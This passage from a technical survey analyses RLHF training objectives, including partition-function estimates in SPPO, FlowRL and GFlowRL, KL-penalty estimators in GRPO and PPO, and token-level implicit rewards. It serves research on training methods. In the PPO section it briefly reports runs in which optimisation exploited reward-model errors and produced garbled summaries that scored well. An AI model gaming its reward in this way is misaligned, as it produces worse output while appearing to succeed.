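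The drawback of using the exact Z is that the optimum changes. Differences in implicit reward now measure differences in rank among the reference model's responses. A response gets a reward of 1 whether it is slightly better than all of them or far better. The spread of rewards is the same whether the responses to a prompt are almost equally good or differ greatly. The optimal policy is close to sampling 1/β + 1 responses from the reference model and keeping the best, or 11 responses at β = 0.1.

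A developer can apply a further function f to the quantile, and Z becomes the integral of exp(f(t)/β) for t from 0 to 1. This can restore a normal distribution of rewards, for which Z has a simple formula, but the distances between rewards then depend on f and not on the original scores. If rewards take only a few values, the quantiles are no longer evenly spread, so the developer has to estimate how often each value occurs.

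QRPO did well in the paper's comparisons. In the LeetCode test described earlier, it passed 32.7% of test cases on average, ahead of both DPO and REBEL (26.1%). These results don't show how much the exact Z helped, because QRPO also differs from both methods in its reward and in training on single responses.

### SPPO and Kimi k1.5 use an average

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace the partition function with a constant. Their method, SPPO, trains in rounds. The current model writes several responses to each prompt, a small preference model compares them, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others. The current model also serves as the reference for that round. With η for 1/β, the loss is

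(log-ratio − η × (win rate − 1/2))².

The exact loss would have log Z in place of η/2. Wu and colleagues justify the constant by imagining that a coin flip decides which response wins each comparison. With many responses, every win rate is then close to 1/2 and log Z is close to η/2. They also work out the opposite case, in which the responses have a strict order. The win rates are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, like QRPO's quantiles, and

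log Z = log((exp(η) − 1)/η).

For η = 1, the formula gives 0.54, close to the constant of 0.5. But the experiments used η = 1,000, for which the formula gives about 993 and the constant is 500. The exact loss would raise the probability of only those responses with a win rate above 99.3%, while SPPO raises the probability of all those above 50%.

A better justification for 1/2, which doesn't depend on coin flips, is that a response from the current model beats another response from the same model half the time on average, whatever the preferences are. The constant is therefore the average reward of the current model's responses, which makes it a good baseline for on-policy training.

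The Chinese company Moonshot AI made a similar choice when training Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It replaced β log Z with the average reward of the responses sampled for each prompt. When the current model is also the reference, this average is close to β log Z only if β is large.

For on-policy training, the average reward can be a better baseline than the exact value of β log Z. Suppose half of the responses pass a test, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, and β is 0.1. With the exact value of 0.93, passing responses start with a weight of 0.07 and failing ones with −0.93. With the average, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and their mean square falls from 0.44 to 0.25, so the updates are less noisy. The exact value can be a worse baseline because it equals the value of the optimal policy, and the current model may still be far from optimal, though Wu and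 colleagues call the exact term "the best possible baseline".

SPPO is only partly on-policy, because the model changes during a round while the responses stay the same, and because the experiments kept only the best and worst of five responses. The constant it uses in place of log Z therefore affects the average update. If each of the five responses always beats those ranked below it and counts half a win against itself, the best has a win rate of 0.9 and the worst 0.1. SPPO's targets for their log-ratios are then 400 and −400. If log Z were calculated from the same five win rates, the targets would be 1.6 and −798.

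Such targets are often impossible to reach, since a log-probability of −200 can't rise by more than 200. In practice, the constant determines how hard training pushes each response up or down. Wu and colleagues see the strong upward push on the winner as an advantage over DPO, which can leave the winner's probability unchanged or lower it. By the earlier argument, the low value of log Z in effect adds supervised training on both responses.

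Three rounds of SPPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score of Mistral 7B Instruct from 17.1% to 28.5%. The best DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained reached 24.2%, and a public model trained with three rounds of DPO reached 26.4%. The experiments varied the number of responses used to estimate win rates but not the constant, so they don't show how much the constant contributed to the gain. Wu and colleagues suggest tuning it for each dataset.

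### FlowRL learns Z with a network

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, train a small network to predict log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Their loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. With n for the number of tokens, it is

(log Z_φ(x) + log-ratio/n − r̂/β)²,

where φ stands for the network's parameters and r̂ is the response's normalised reward. To calculate it, the code subtracts the average reward of the group of responses sampled for the prompt and divides by the standard deviation. A clipped weight on each loss corrects for small differences between the current model and the one that wrote the responses. Zhu and colleagues set 1/β to 15.

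Without the division by n, the optimum is the same π* as in the KL-regularised objective. They present the method as matching a distribution of rewards instead of maximising reward, but that contrast applies only to reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

Dividing by n also weakens the on-policy argument, because the average that has to vanish is now

Σ π(y|x) × (1/n) × ∇log π(y|x) = ∇E[1/n].

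This is zero only if the update can't change response lengths. Otherwise, overestimating log Z pushes the model towards longer responses, and underestimating it pushes the model towards shorter ones.

### Does the learned Z help?

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the network's output with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, which matched the network's observed outputs. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. GRPO is a widely used reinforcement-learning method that compares each response's reward with the average of its group.

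| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| FlowRL, learned Z | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| FlowRL, random Z | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% | 50.4% |

Replacing the network's estimate of Z with random numbers slightly raised the 7B model's score, from 35.61% to 36.19%. Liu and colleagues argue that removing an informative Z would have caused a sharp drop. But in on-policy training, replacing even a perfect Z with noise doesn't change the average update, so the test can't show whether the network had learned anything. The 32B model scored 3.7 points lower with random numbers, which could be due to noisier updates or chance differences between runs.

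FlowRL's loss gives a stronger reason to doubt the network. For a given policy, the loss is lowest when log Z_φ(x) equals the average of r̂/β − log-ratio/n over the model's responses. Each group's normalised rewards average zero, and the average log-ratio per token is usually small, so the best output is close to zero for every prompt and the network has almost nothing to learn.

The network may also make training unstable. In a public log of a FlowRL run, Liu and colleagues found that the gradient's size exceeded one million in 55 of 421 steps. This never happened with GRPO or their own method. They attribute the instability to the network, which starts untrained and has only a few hundred steps to learn its task. But they didn't include the random-number version in this comparison, so the rest of the loss could have caused some or all of the instability.

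### GFlowRL's average is a lower bound

GFlowRL replaces the network with an average over the group of responses already sampled for each prompt:

average of (r/β − log-ratio).

Apart from sampling error, this is the KL-regularised objective divided by β. The first derivation showed that the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), so the average is

log Z(x) − KL(π‖π*).

The average is therefore a lower bound on log Z. It is below log Z until the model reaches the optimum, where Liu and colleagues prove that it is exact. In the three-response example, it starts at 0.7 and rises to 1.027 during training. The gap does no harm in on-policy training, where the average is a suitable baseline. With responses from another model, the average may be above or below log Z, and the error would distort the result.

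The published loss departs from this derivation by dividing the log-ratio by the response length. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this shifts the optimum when lengths vary, but expect the effect to be small. The printed formulas also use the whole log-ratio in the average but the per-token log-ratio in the loss, so subtracting one from the other doesn't centre the result on zero.

GFlowRL beat FlowRL by 5.3 points with the 7B model, but it also limits how much any one response can affect the update. Without that limit it scored 37.0%, only 1.4 points above FlowRL, so most of the gain depends on the limit and not on the new estimate of Z alone. GFlowRL's clearest advantage is stability, since it trained two Qwen3 models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge.

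The result for a variant labelled "ConstantLogZ" doesn't fit the others. It scored only 25.3% with the 7B model, although random numbers centred on a constant scored 36.2%. Elsewhere the paper attributes the 25.3% to a different loss, which minimises the variance of the estimates of log Z. The label may therefore be misleading, and the score is weak evidence that a constant fails.

A proposal from February 2026 gives the learned partition function another purpose, scheduling training prompts by difficulty. The on-policy argument doesn't count against this, because it concerns only the value's role in the loss. With pass/fail rewards, the formula for Z gives the reference model's pass rate:

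p = (Z(x) − 1)/(exp(1/β) − 1).

A trainer could use the estimated partition function to skip prompts that the model always or never solves. This use requires an accurate estimate, and the network that produces it has to train on the original rewards, because subtracting each group's average reward removes most of the information about how difficult a prompt is.

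## Does reinforcement-learning code optimise the objective on paper?

Reinforcement-learning code often optimises a different objective from the one on paper. The exact KL penalty is an average over every response the model could write, so code estimates it from samples, and an estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, in effect penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction from the derivation. It also divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation, which gives each prompt its own penalty weight β. Many recent recipes drop the penalty.

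### PPO and GRPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples a batch of responses and takes several gradient steps on it. Each token has an advantage, which estimates how much better the response turned out than a second network, the value model, predicted at that point. Because the model changes between steps, PPO multiplies the advantage by the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. Once this ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the token stops contributing gradient that would move the ratio further outside it. In RLHF, the reward for a token is −β times its log-ratio relative to the reference model, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

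Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, has no value model. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every token of a response the same advantage,

(r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss. The code then departs from the derivation by differentiating the formula for the estimated penalty.

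### Three estimates of one divergence

Let u be πref(y|x)/π(y|x), the inverse of the ratio inside the log-ratio. John Schulman, one of PPO's inventors, described three estimates of KL(π‖πref) in a blog post:

- k1 = log-ratio
- k2 = (log-ratio)²/2
- k3 = log-ratio + u − 1

The average of k1 over the model's own responses is the KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because the average of u is Σ π × πref/π = 1. The average of k2 is different, but close when the two models are similar. The table gives all three at the optimum of the three-response example, where the true divergence is 0.323.

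| Response | π* | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0.528 | 0.766 |
| B | 0.292 | −0.027 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.529 | 0.973 | 0.473 | 0.351 |
| Average | | 0.323 | 0.345 | 0.323 |

GRPO uses k3 because it usually varies less than k1 and is never negative, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). These are good reasons for measuring the divergence with k3, but training depends on the gradient.

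### The gradient depends on where the estimate goes

A change in the parameters affects the KL divergence in two ways. It changes the log-ratio of each response, and it changes how often the model writes each response. The full gradient is

∇KL(π‖πref) = Σ ∇π × log-ratio + Σ π ∇log π = E[log-ratio × ∇log π].

The second sum vanishes, as in the earlier argument about baselines. Differentiating an estimate on sampled responses treats the sample as fixed, so it misses the change in how often the model writes each response. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what remains for each estimate when the model has just written the responses:

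- The gradient of k1 is ∇log π, which averages zero. The code adds noise and no penalty.
- The gradient of k2 is log-ratio × ∇log π, which is correct on average, although k2 itself is biased.
- The gradient of k3 is (1 − u)∇log π, which averages −Σ πref ∇log π. This is the gradient of KL(πref‖π), the divergence with the two models swapped.

Tang and Munos add that k3 restrains the model only by accident. Multiplying the term u − 1 by any constant leaves the average of k3 unchanged but multiplies the penalty's gradient by that constant, so all of the restraint comes from a term meant to reduce noise.

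Early RLHF code put k1 in the reward instead. The program then treats r − β × log-ratio as a fixed score for the response and multiplies it by ∇log π. The average is

E[(r − β × log-ratio) ∇log π] = ∇J,

the exact gradient of the KL-regularised objective.

Putting k3 in the reward gives a penalty whose gradient is ∇KL(π‖πref) − ∇KL(πref‖π). The subtracted term pushes the model away from the reference. In the table, k3 is highest for A, whose probability has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.179, so this penalty would lower it further. For a single choice among responses, the resulting objective has no optimum, because it grows without limit as the probability of any response approaches zero.

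### What reward does the k3 loss imply?

For a single choice, a k3 loss leads to the policy that maximises E[r] − β KL(πref‖π). Setting the derivative with respect to each probability equal to a constant λ gives r + β πref/π = λ, or

π(y|x) = β πref(y|x) / (λ − r(x,y)).

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying λ − r by π and summing over responses shows that λ is the policy's average reward plus β. So at the optimum, no response can have a reward that exceeds the average by β or more.

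In the three-response example λ is 2.353, and the policy is (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) instead of (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). It scores 1.014 on the KL-regularised objective, close to the maximum of 1.027. The implicit reward is less accurate, with C above B by 1.34 and B above A by 0.55, although both true differences are 1. Treated as Bradley-Terry rewards, these values imply that annotators choose C over B 79% of the time and B over A 63% of the time, when both figures should be 73%.

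The reward can still be recovered from this policy, but with a different formula. Solving for r gives r = λ − β πref/π, so −β πref/π is the reward minus the offset λ. In the example this gives −2.353, −1.353 and −0.353, which differ from one another by the same amounts as the rewards. The formula holds only at the exact optimum.

The two penalties differ more when β is small. KL(π‖πref) is large when the model writes responses that the reference would almost never write, and KL(πref‖π) is large when the model stops writing responses that the reference would write. With β = 0.1 in the example, the exact penalty leaves A with a probability of about 5 in a billion, while the k3 loss leaves it with 2.5%.

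The k3 loss lets rare responses with high rewards become much more probable than the exact objective does. Suppose β is 0.04, one response passes a test and gets a reward of 1, and all others fail and get 0. If the reference model gives the passing response a probability of 10^(−12), its probability is 6.7% at the exact optimum and 96% at the k3 optimum. Training reaches the k3 optimum only if the model happens to generate that response during training.

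### Effects on later tokens

The single-choice result is only approximate for text, because the code sums the penalty over tokens. An early token affects which continuations follow, and those continuations have KL penalties of their own. A penalty in the loss leaves out this effect.

For example, suppose the model chooses between two first tokens, A and B, with the same probabilities as the reference. Its continuation has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference's after A, and zero after B. The exact gradient makes A less likely. With k2 or k3 in the loss, the penalty on the first token has a gradient of zero, because the model matches the reference there. So k2 gives the correct gradient for a single choice, but only part of it for a sequence. Putting k1 in the reward gives the whole gradient, provided that each token's advantage includes the penalties on later tokens.

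*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds this missing part to GRPO by subtracting β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios from each token's advantage. In the paper's main large-model experiment on mathematics, this change raised pass@16, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 16 attempts.

### Do the wrong gradients matter in training?

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They tested k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, and sampled five responses to each problem.

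| Estimate | Place | Average gradient for a single choice | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | ∇KL(π‖πref) − ∇KL(πref‖π) | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | ∇KL(πref‖π) | Stable |

The results fit the derivations well. Using k1 in the loss should add noise but no effective penalty, and the stable runs with k1 in the loss did about as well as runs without a penalty. With Llama, three of the four values of β made these runs unstable. Runs with k3 in the reward failed at every β.

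Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05 with Qwen, its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss was 6% on two mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. With Llama, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

Part of this gap may arise because the same β need not restrain a model equally in the two versions, and performance fell as β rose. A further test by Shah and colleagues supports the gradient explanation. They added an estimate to both the reward and the loss, which supplies both parts of the true gradient and so corrects k3 as well as k1. With Qwen at β = 0.1, both combined versions beat k3 in the loss alone.

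These results don't show that a KL penalty is necessary. When the team trained Qwen3 4B to predict the inputs and outputs of short programs, the run without a penalty did best. The penalty helped more in asynchronous training, where an older copy of the model generates the responses to save time. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, asynchronous training was unstable without a penalty. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss stabilised it, with a β of only 0.005.

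k3 in the loss can also fail if the code applies it to whole responses. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports sudden spikes in the gradient with k3 and stable training with k2. If a response has a log-ratio of −20, k2 gives its gradient a weight of −20, while k3 gives it about −485 million.

### Dividing by the standard deviation changes β

GRPO's advantage subtracts the group's average reward, which is harmless centring, and then divides by the standard deviation s(x). With a large group and an exact KL penalty, the objective for one prompt becomes

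E[r]/s(x) − β KL(π‖πref) = (1/s(x)) × (E[r] − β s(x) KL(π‖πref)).

The prompt's effective β is therefore β × s(x). When the reward is 1 or 0 and the pass rate is p, s(x) is √(p(1 − p)). The table uses β = 0.04, once a default for GRPO in the TRL library.

| Pass rate | s(x) | Effective β | Implicit reward of a pass minus that of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.020 | 2.0 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.30 | 0.012 | 3.3 |
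| 1% or 99% | 0.10 | 0.004 | 10 |

The true reward difference between a pass and a fail is 1 on every prompt, but the difference in implicit reward is larger on very easy and very hard prompts. Ordinary preference data leave each prompt's reward offset unknown but put reward differences on a common scale across prompts. Standardisation removes that scale as well. Each prompt's pass rate changes during training, so its effective β changes too.

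Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, combine standardisation with the k3 loss and solve for the policy that GRPO leaves unchanged. For large groups, this policy has the same form as the k3 optimum, with β s(x) in place of β. In the three-response example, their equation gives a policy of about (0.172, 0.186, 0.642), at which s(x) is 0.77.

If a prompt has only two possible answers, the size of the reward difference has no effect. With large groups, the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% at β = 0.04, whether its reward is higher by 0.001 or by 1,000. With groups of two, the advantages are always 1 and −1, so GRPO again uses only the order of the rewards. Vojnovic and Yun note that returning to the RLHF optimum requires both an exact KL penalty and no division by the standard deviation. Correcting only the penalty can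 leave more than one solution, because a policy that concentrates on one answer lowers s(x), which weakens the penalty.

Standardisation also changes how much weight each prompt gets. Yao and colleagues show that for pass/fail rewards, GRPO's average update without the penalty follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p, where p is the prompt's pass rate. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias and removes the division by the standard deviation in its variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right").

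Small groups limit the distortion. With eight responses and pass/fail rewards, 1/s(x) lies between 2 and about 3 unless all the rewards are equal. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured an average 1/s(x) of 2.84 on hard prompts and 2.43 on easy ones, a 17% difference. Groups with identical rewards, which give no update, caused a larger difference. Hard prompts contributed to an average of 2.1 steps per run and easy ones to 5.3.

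Standardisation also interferes with putting k1 in the reward, the only placement that gives the right KL gradient. If the code standardises the total reward, it rescales the KL penalty too. When all eight responses fail, their rewards differ only in the log-ratios, and standardising scales those differences to the same size whatever the value of β. Yao and colleagues observed a collapse with this combination. The successful runs by Shah and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation, so the two findings are compatible.

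Removing the division seems to help, or at least not to hurt. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to state its confidence accurately, and removing the division raised scores by 0.06 on average.

GRPO's loss also divides each response's contribution by its length. Each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore penalised a tenth as much as each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the model can reduce its penalty by writing longer wrong answers. Correct answers are rewarded more per token when they are short. Liu and colleagues found the same division in every open-source PPO implementation they examined, although PPO's published objective doesn't contain it.

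### Clipping the log-ratio

A few responses can have extreme log-ratios, which make the estimated penalty noisy, so code sometimes limits the log-ratio to between −τ and τ. This is separate from PPO's clipping, which limits how far a batch of updates can move the model from the version that generated the responses.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, separate two effects. Clipping reduces the sampling error, which shrinks anyway as the number of prompts and responses grows. But it also changes the objective by up to

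β × E[amount by which |log-ratio| exceeds τ],

and more data does not reduce this error.

Once a log-ratio passes τ, moving further from the reference does not increase the penalty. The clipped penalties of two responses can differ by at most 2βτ, so if their rewards differ by more than that, the clipped objective always favours the response with the higher reward. In the three-response example with β = 1 and τ = 0.4, that limit is 0.8, while the rewards of C and B differ by 1. The clipped objective is highest for a policy that always answers C, but that policy scores worse than the untrained reference model on the exact objective.

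Tang and colleagues suggest choosing τ so that clipping affects a set share of responses, with a smaller share for larger samples. Their formula gives 4.4% for 10,000 prompts with four responses each at 95% confidence. The rule minimises a bound on the error in measuring the objective for a given policy. It doesn't account for how clipping changes the best policy, so a developer who wants to interpret the learned reward has reason to clip less.

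### Small details in PPO code

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts and lists more than 20 details that are missing from the equations. Some of these details help the code optimise the objective as written. For example, the researchers turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it makes the log-probabilities in the KL penalty irreproducible.

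Other details change the reward. The reward model learns to score a summary only at the token that ends it, so an unfinished summary has no valid score, and the code gives it −1 instead. This teaches the model to finish within the limit only if finished summaries score higher than −1. For one post, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave the starting model's summary −3.4 and the human-written one −1.7. If training had used that reward model, an unfinished summary would have scored higher than both. Adding the same constant to every reward-model score for a prompt has no effect when the code compares only those scores, but it does when unfinished summaries get a fixed −1.

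An optional step called reward whitening has a similar side effect. It rescales the token rewards in a batch to a standard deviation of 1 but keeps their average m. With s for the original standard deviation, a token reward r becomes

r/s + m(1 − 1/s).

The first term rescales the score and the KL penalty together, so unlike GRPO's standardisation it leaves β unchanged. The second adds the same constant to every token's reward, which can change which behaviour is best, as the example from *Parenting* showed. With m = 0.05 and s = 0.5, it subtracts 0.05 for each extra token. This may be why Huang and colleagues found that whitening led to shorter summaries.

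β may not be constant either. Lambert's online book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early PPO implementations that adjusted the penalty during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. A developer who wants to compute implicit rewards from such a model would need the final value of β, and even that is correct only if training had settled there.

Optimising the stated objective correctly can still produce bad responses. Two of Huang and colleagues' runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 and scored higher on the KL-regularised objective than the other runs. The resulting summaries ran words together without spaces, and a GPT judge preferred them to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. The optimiser had exploited errors in the reward model. The judge preferred summaries from the team's best 6.9-billion-parameter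 model to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

### What do recent recipes do?

Many recipes for training on problems with checkable answers now omit the KL term. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two successful open recipes from 2025, as examples. Shah and colleagues report that the training library Prime-RL seems to have removed its KL loss entirely. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (November 2026) uses neither a KL penalty nor a reference model and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

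Liu and colleagues give the usual justification for dropping the penalty. In RLHF, it keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, but a program that checks answers is accurate everywhere, so the penalty just uses up memory and computation. This addresses only one of the penalty's purposes. Without the penalty, the starting model no longer appears in the objective. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says this can allow catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities that the reward doesn't test.

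The penalty can also stabilise training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end of each output and was rarely positive, and a KL penalty with β = 0.04 prevented this. The result is little evidence about the effect of staying close to a pretrained model, because the models were trained from scratch and the penalty was measured against the model that generated the current batch.

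DeepSeek, which introduced GRPO, has kept the penalty and corrected it. The report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling time. This ratio is 1 for a fresh sample, but its gradient isn't zero, and it restores the missing part:

k3 × ∇log π + (1 − u)∇log π = log-ratio × ∇log π.

Vojnovic and Yun had proposed the same correction ten months earlier. According to DeepSeek, it prevents very large updates on tokens that have become much less likely than they were under the reference model. When a token's probability is a thousandth of its reference value, the original gradient has a weight of −999 and the corrected one has a weight of −6.9. The correction applies to each token separately, so it still leaves out each token's effect on later tokens.

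DeepSeek-V3.2 also drops the division by the standard deviation but keeps the division by length. Its developers set β, the strength of the penalty, separately for each subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, compare how the other recipes in this table treat the standard deviation.

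| Recipe | KL penalty | Standard deviation of each group |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO (2024) | k3 in the loss | Divides by it |
| Dr. GRPO (2025) | None | Ignores it |
| DAPO (2025) | None | Divides by it and discards groups where it is zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Corrected k3, sometimes weak or absent | Ignores it |

Some recipes keep the penalty but periodically reset the reference to the current model. If each round reached its exact optimum, this would be equivalent to dividing β by the number of rounds. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) confirmed this for the reward model's score, but found that true quality was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β. The formula for the optimum therefore doesn't fully describe what resets do in training.

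The formula no longer applies when a recipe has no penalty (β = 0). If rewards are pass/fail, every policy that always passes is then equally good, however it divides its probability among the passing responses. Training may make one passing response a thousand times as likely as it was under the starting model and another a thousand times less likely, even though both have the same reward. Their log-ratios then depend on which responses the model happened to sample and how the updates generalised, and no choice of β turns them into the reward.

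## Do token-level scores represent reward, advantage or value?

At DPO's exact optimum, each token's part of the implicit reward is an advantage: the reward earned at that token plus the change in the reward expected from the rest of the response. A running total of these parts measures value, and the total over a complete response measures reward, up to an offset that depends only on the prompt. In practice, token scores locate some reasoning errors but miss many on hard problems.

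The parts exist because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum. Let s be the prompt and the tokens so far, and a the next token. The token's score is

β log(π(a|s)/πref(a|s)).

Developers use token-level scores as rewards for single steps because labelling every step is expensive. The original derivation doesn't justify this use, since it treats the whole response as one choice.

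### The derivation for single tokens

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeat the derivation token by token. Let r(s,a) be the reward for adding token a, and s′ the text that results. The value V(s) is the best KL-regularised objective that any policy can achieve from s onwards, and it is zero once the response has ended. Adding a is then worth r(s,a) + V(s′). Choosing one token has the same form as choosing one response, so the optimum is

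π*(a|s) = πref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β) / exp(V(s)/β).

The probabilities must add up to one, so V(s) is β log Σ πref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) + V(s′))/β), with the sum running over every possible next token. Taking logarithms gives

β log(π*(a|s)/πref(a|s)) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The right side is the advantage of a, which is how much better this token is than the value of the position before it. When we add the scores over a whole response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The sum is the total reward minus V(x), where V(x) = β log Z(x).

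Yao and colleagues' correction to GRPO fits this result. At the optimum, the remaining reward minus β times the sum of the current and later log-ratios equals V(s), whichever token comes next. Training therefore stops there if the reward is not standardised.

### Two tokens worked in full

Suppose the earlier responses A, B and C are "No.", "Yes." and "Yes!", each with two tokens. Their rewards are still 0, 1 and 2, given at the last token. The reference model starts with "Yes" half the time and then adds a full stop with probability 0.6 or an exclamation mark with probability 0.4. With β = 1, the value after "Yes" is log(0.6e + 0.4e²), or 1.523, the value after "No" is 0, and the prompt's value is 1.027.

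| Response | Score of first token | Score of second token | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "No." | 0 − 1.027 = −1.027 | 0 − 0 = 0 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B: "Yes." | 1.523 − 1.027 = 0.496 | 1 − 1.523 = −0.523 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C: "Yes!" | 1.523 − 1.027 = 0.496 | 2 − 1.523 = 0.477 | 0.973 | 2 |

"Yes" has no reward but has a positive score because good responses begin with it. The full stop in B has a reward of 1 but a negative score because the expected reward before it was higher than 1.

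Now suppose that "Yes" earns 1 and the exclamation mark earns another 1. The value after "Yes" falls to 0.523, but each response's total reward and every score in the table stay the same. Even perfect token scores therefore can't show which tokens earned the reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward, but only up to changes of this kind, which add Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each token's reward for some function Φ.

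Token scores can be wrong more easily when the preference data are incomplete. If annotators compare only A and C, the DPO loss is equally low when "Yes" scores 0.566, "No" scores −1.434 and all second tokens score zero. C still scores 2 more than A, but the exclamation mark gets no credit.

### When people judge decisions

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people compare total rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2023) argues that people judge decisions instead. In its example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows the agent taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts an even split, but most people would prefer the clip in which the agent approaches the goal.

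Regret measures this difference by adding up how far each action falls short of the best available one. It is 0 for the better clip and 4 for the other. This setting has no KL penalty, so the best action has an advantage of zero and regret is the negative of the summed advantages. If preferences follow regret, a network that developers fit as a reward has learned the advantage instead.

Using that advantage as a reward doesn't change the optimal policies if its maximum is exactly zero in every state, because the best actions then get zero reward and all others get less. But as the example from *Parenting* showed, comparisons of equally long clips can't reveal a constant added at every step, so a learned advantage may be too high or too low throughout. The agent then gains by never finishing if some loop of actions has a positive total, and by finishing if every loop has a negative total.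 Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with using it directly to choose the best action. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds with simulated preferences, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which did better in 73 of those 75.

When annotators compare complete responses to the same prompt, the reward and regret theories predict the same labels, because regret is V(x) minus the total reward and V(x) is the same for both responses. The distinction matters in conversations, where an annotator may judge a reply partly by how the conversation might continue. If so, choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct, but adding up scores over several turns requires the right zero point, which comparisons within prompts don't determine.

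*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends log-ratio scores to the steps of AI agents, using comparisons of whole trajectories. If the agent's environment responds unpredictably, the reward and advantage theories also differ because total reward includes good and bad luck that summed advantages leave out.

### Step scores from right-or-wrong labels

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Its training data usually come from human labels or from sampling many continuations of every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains one using only the correctness of the final answer. Its cross-entropy loss is BCO's loss with the offset fixed at zero, so the code needs no partition function. Training raises h, the implicit reward of a whole solution, when the answer is right and lowers it when wrong. A step's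 score is the sum of its token scores.

They prove that the running total after any token equals

β log E[exp(h/β)],

where the average is over the reference model's continuations from that point. The proof is short. Multiplying the reference probability of each continuation by exp(h/β) turns it into the trained model's probability, times a factor that depends only on the tokens so far. The trained model's probabilities add up to one, so only that factor remains.

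This identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so the running total is a value for the model's implicit reward h whether or not h reflects correctness. Yuan and colleagues also prove that the running total lies between the average and the maximum of h over the continuations. They take this to suggest that the total may be more accurate than estimates from sampling, but both bounds also depend on h.

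The running total is zero at the start of a response, whatever the prompt. If the total is read as log-odds, the identity therefore implies a 50% chance of success on both the easiest problem and an impossible one.

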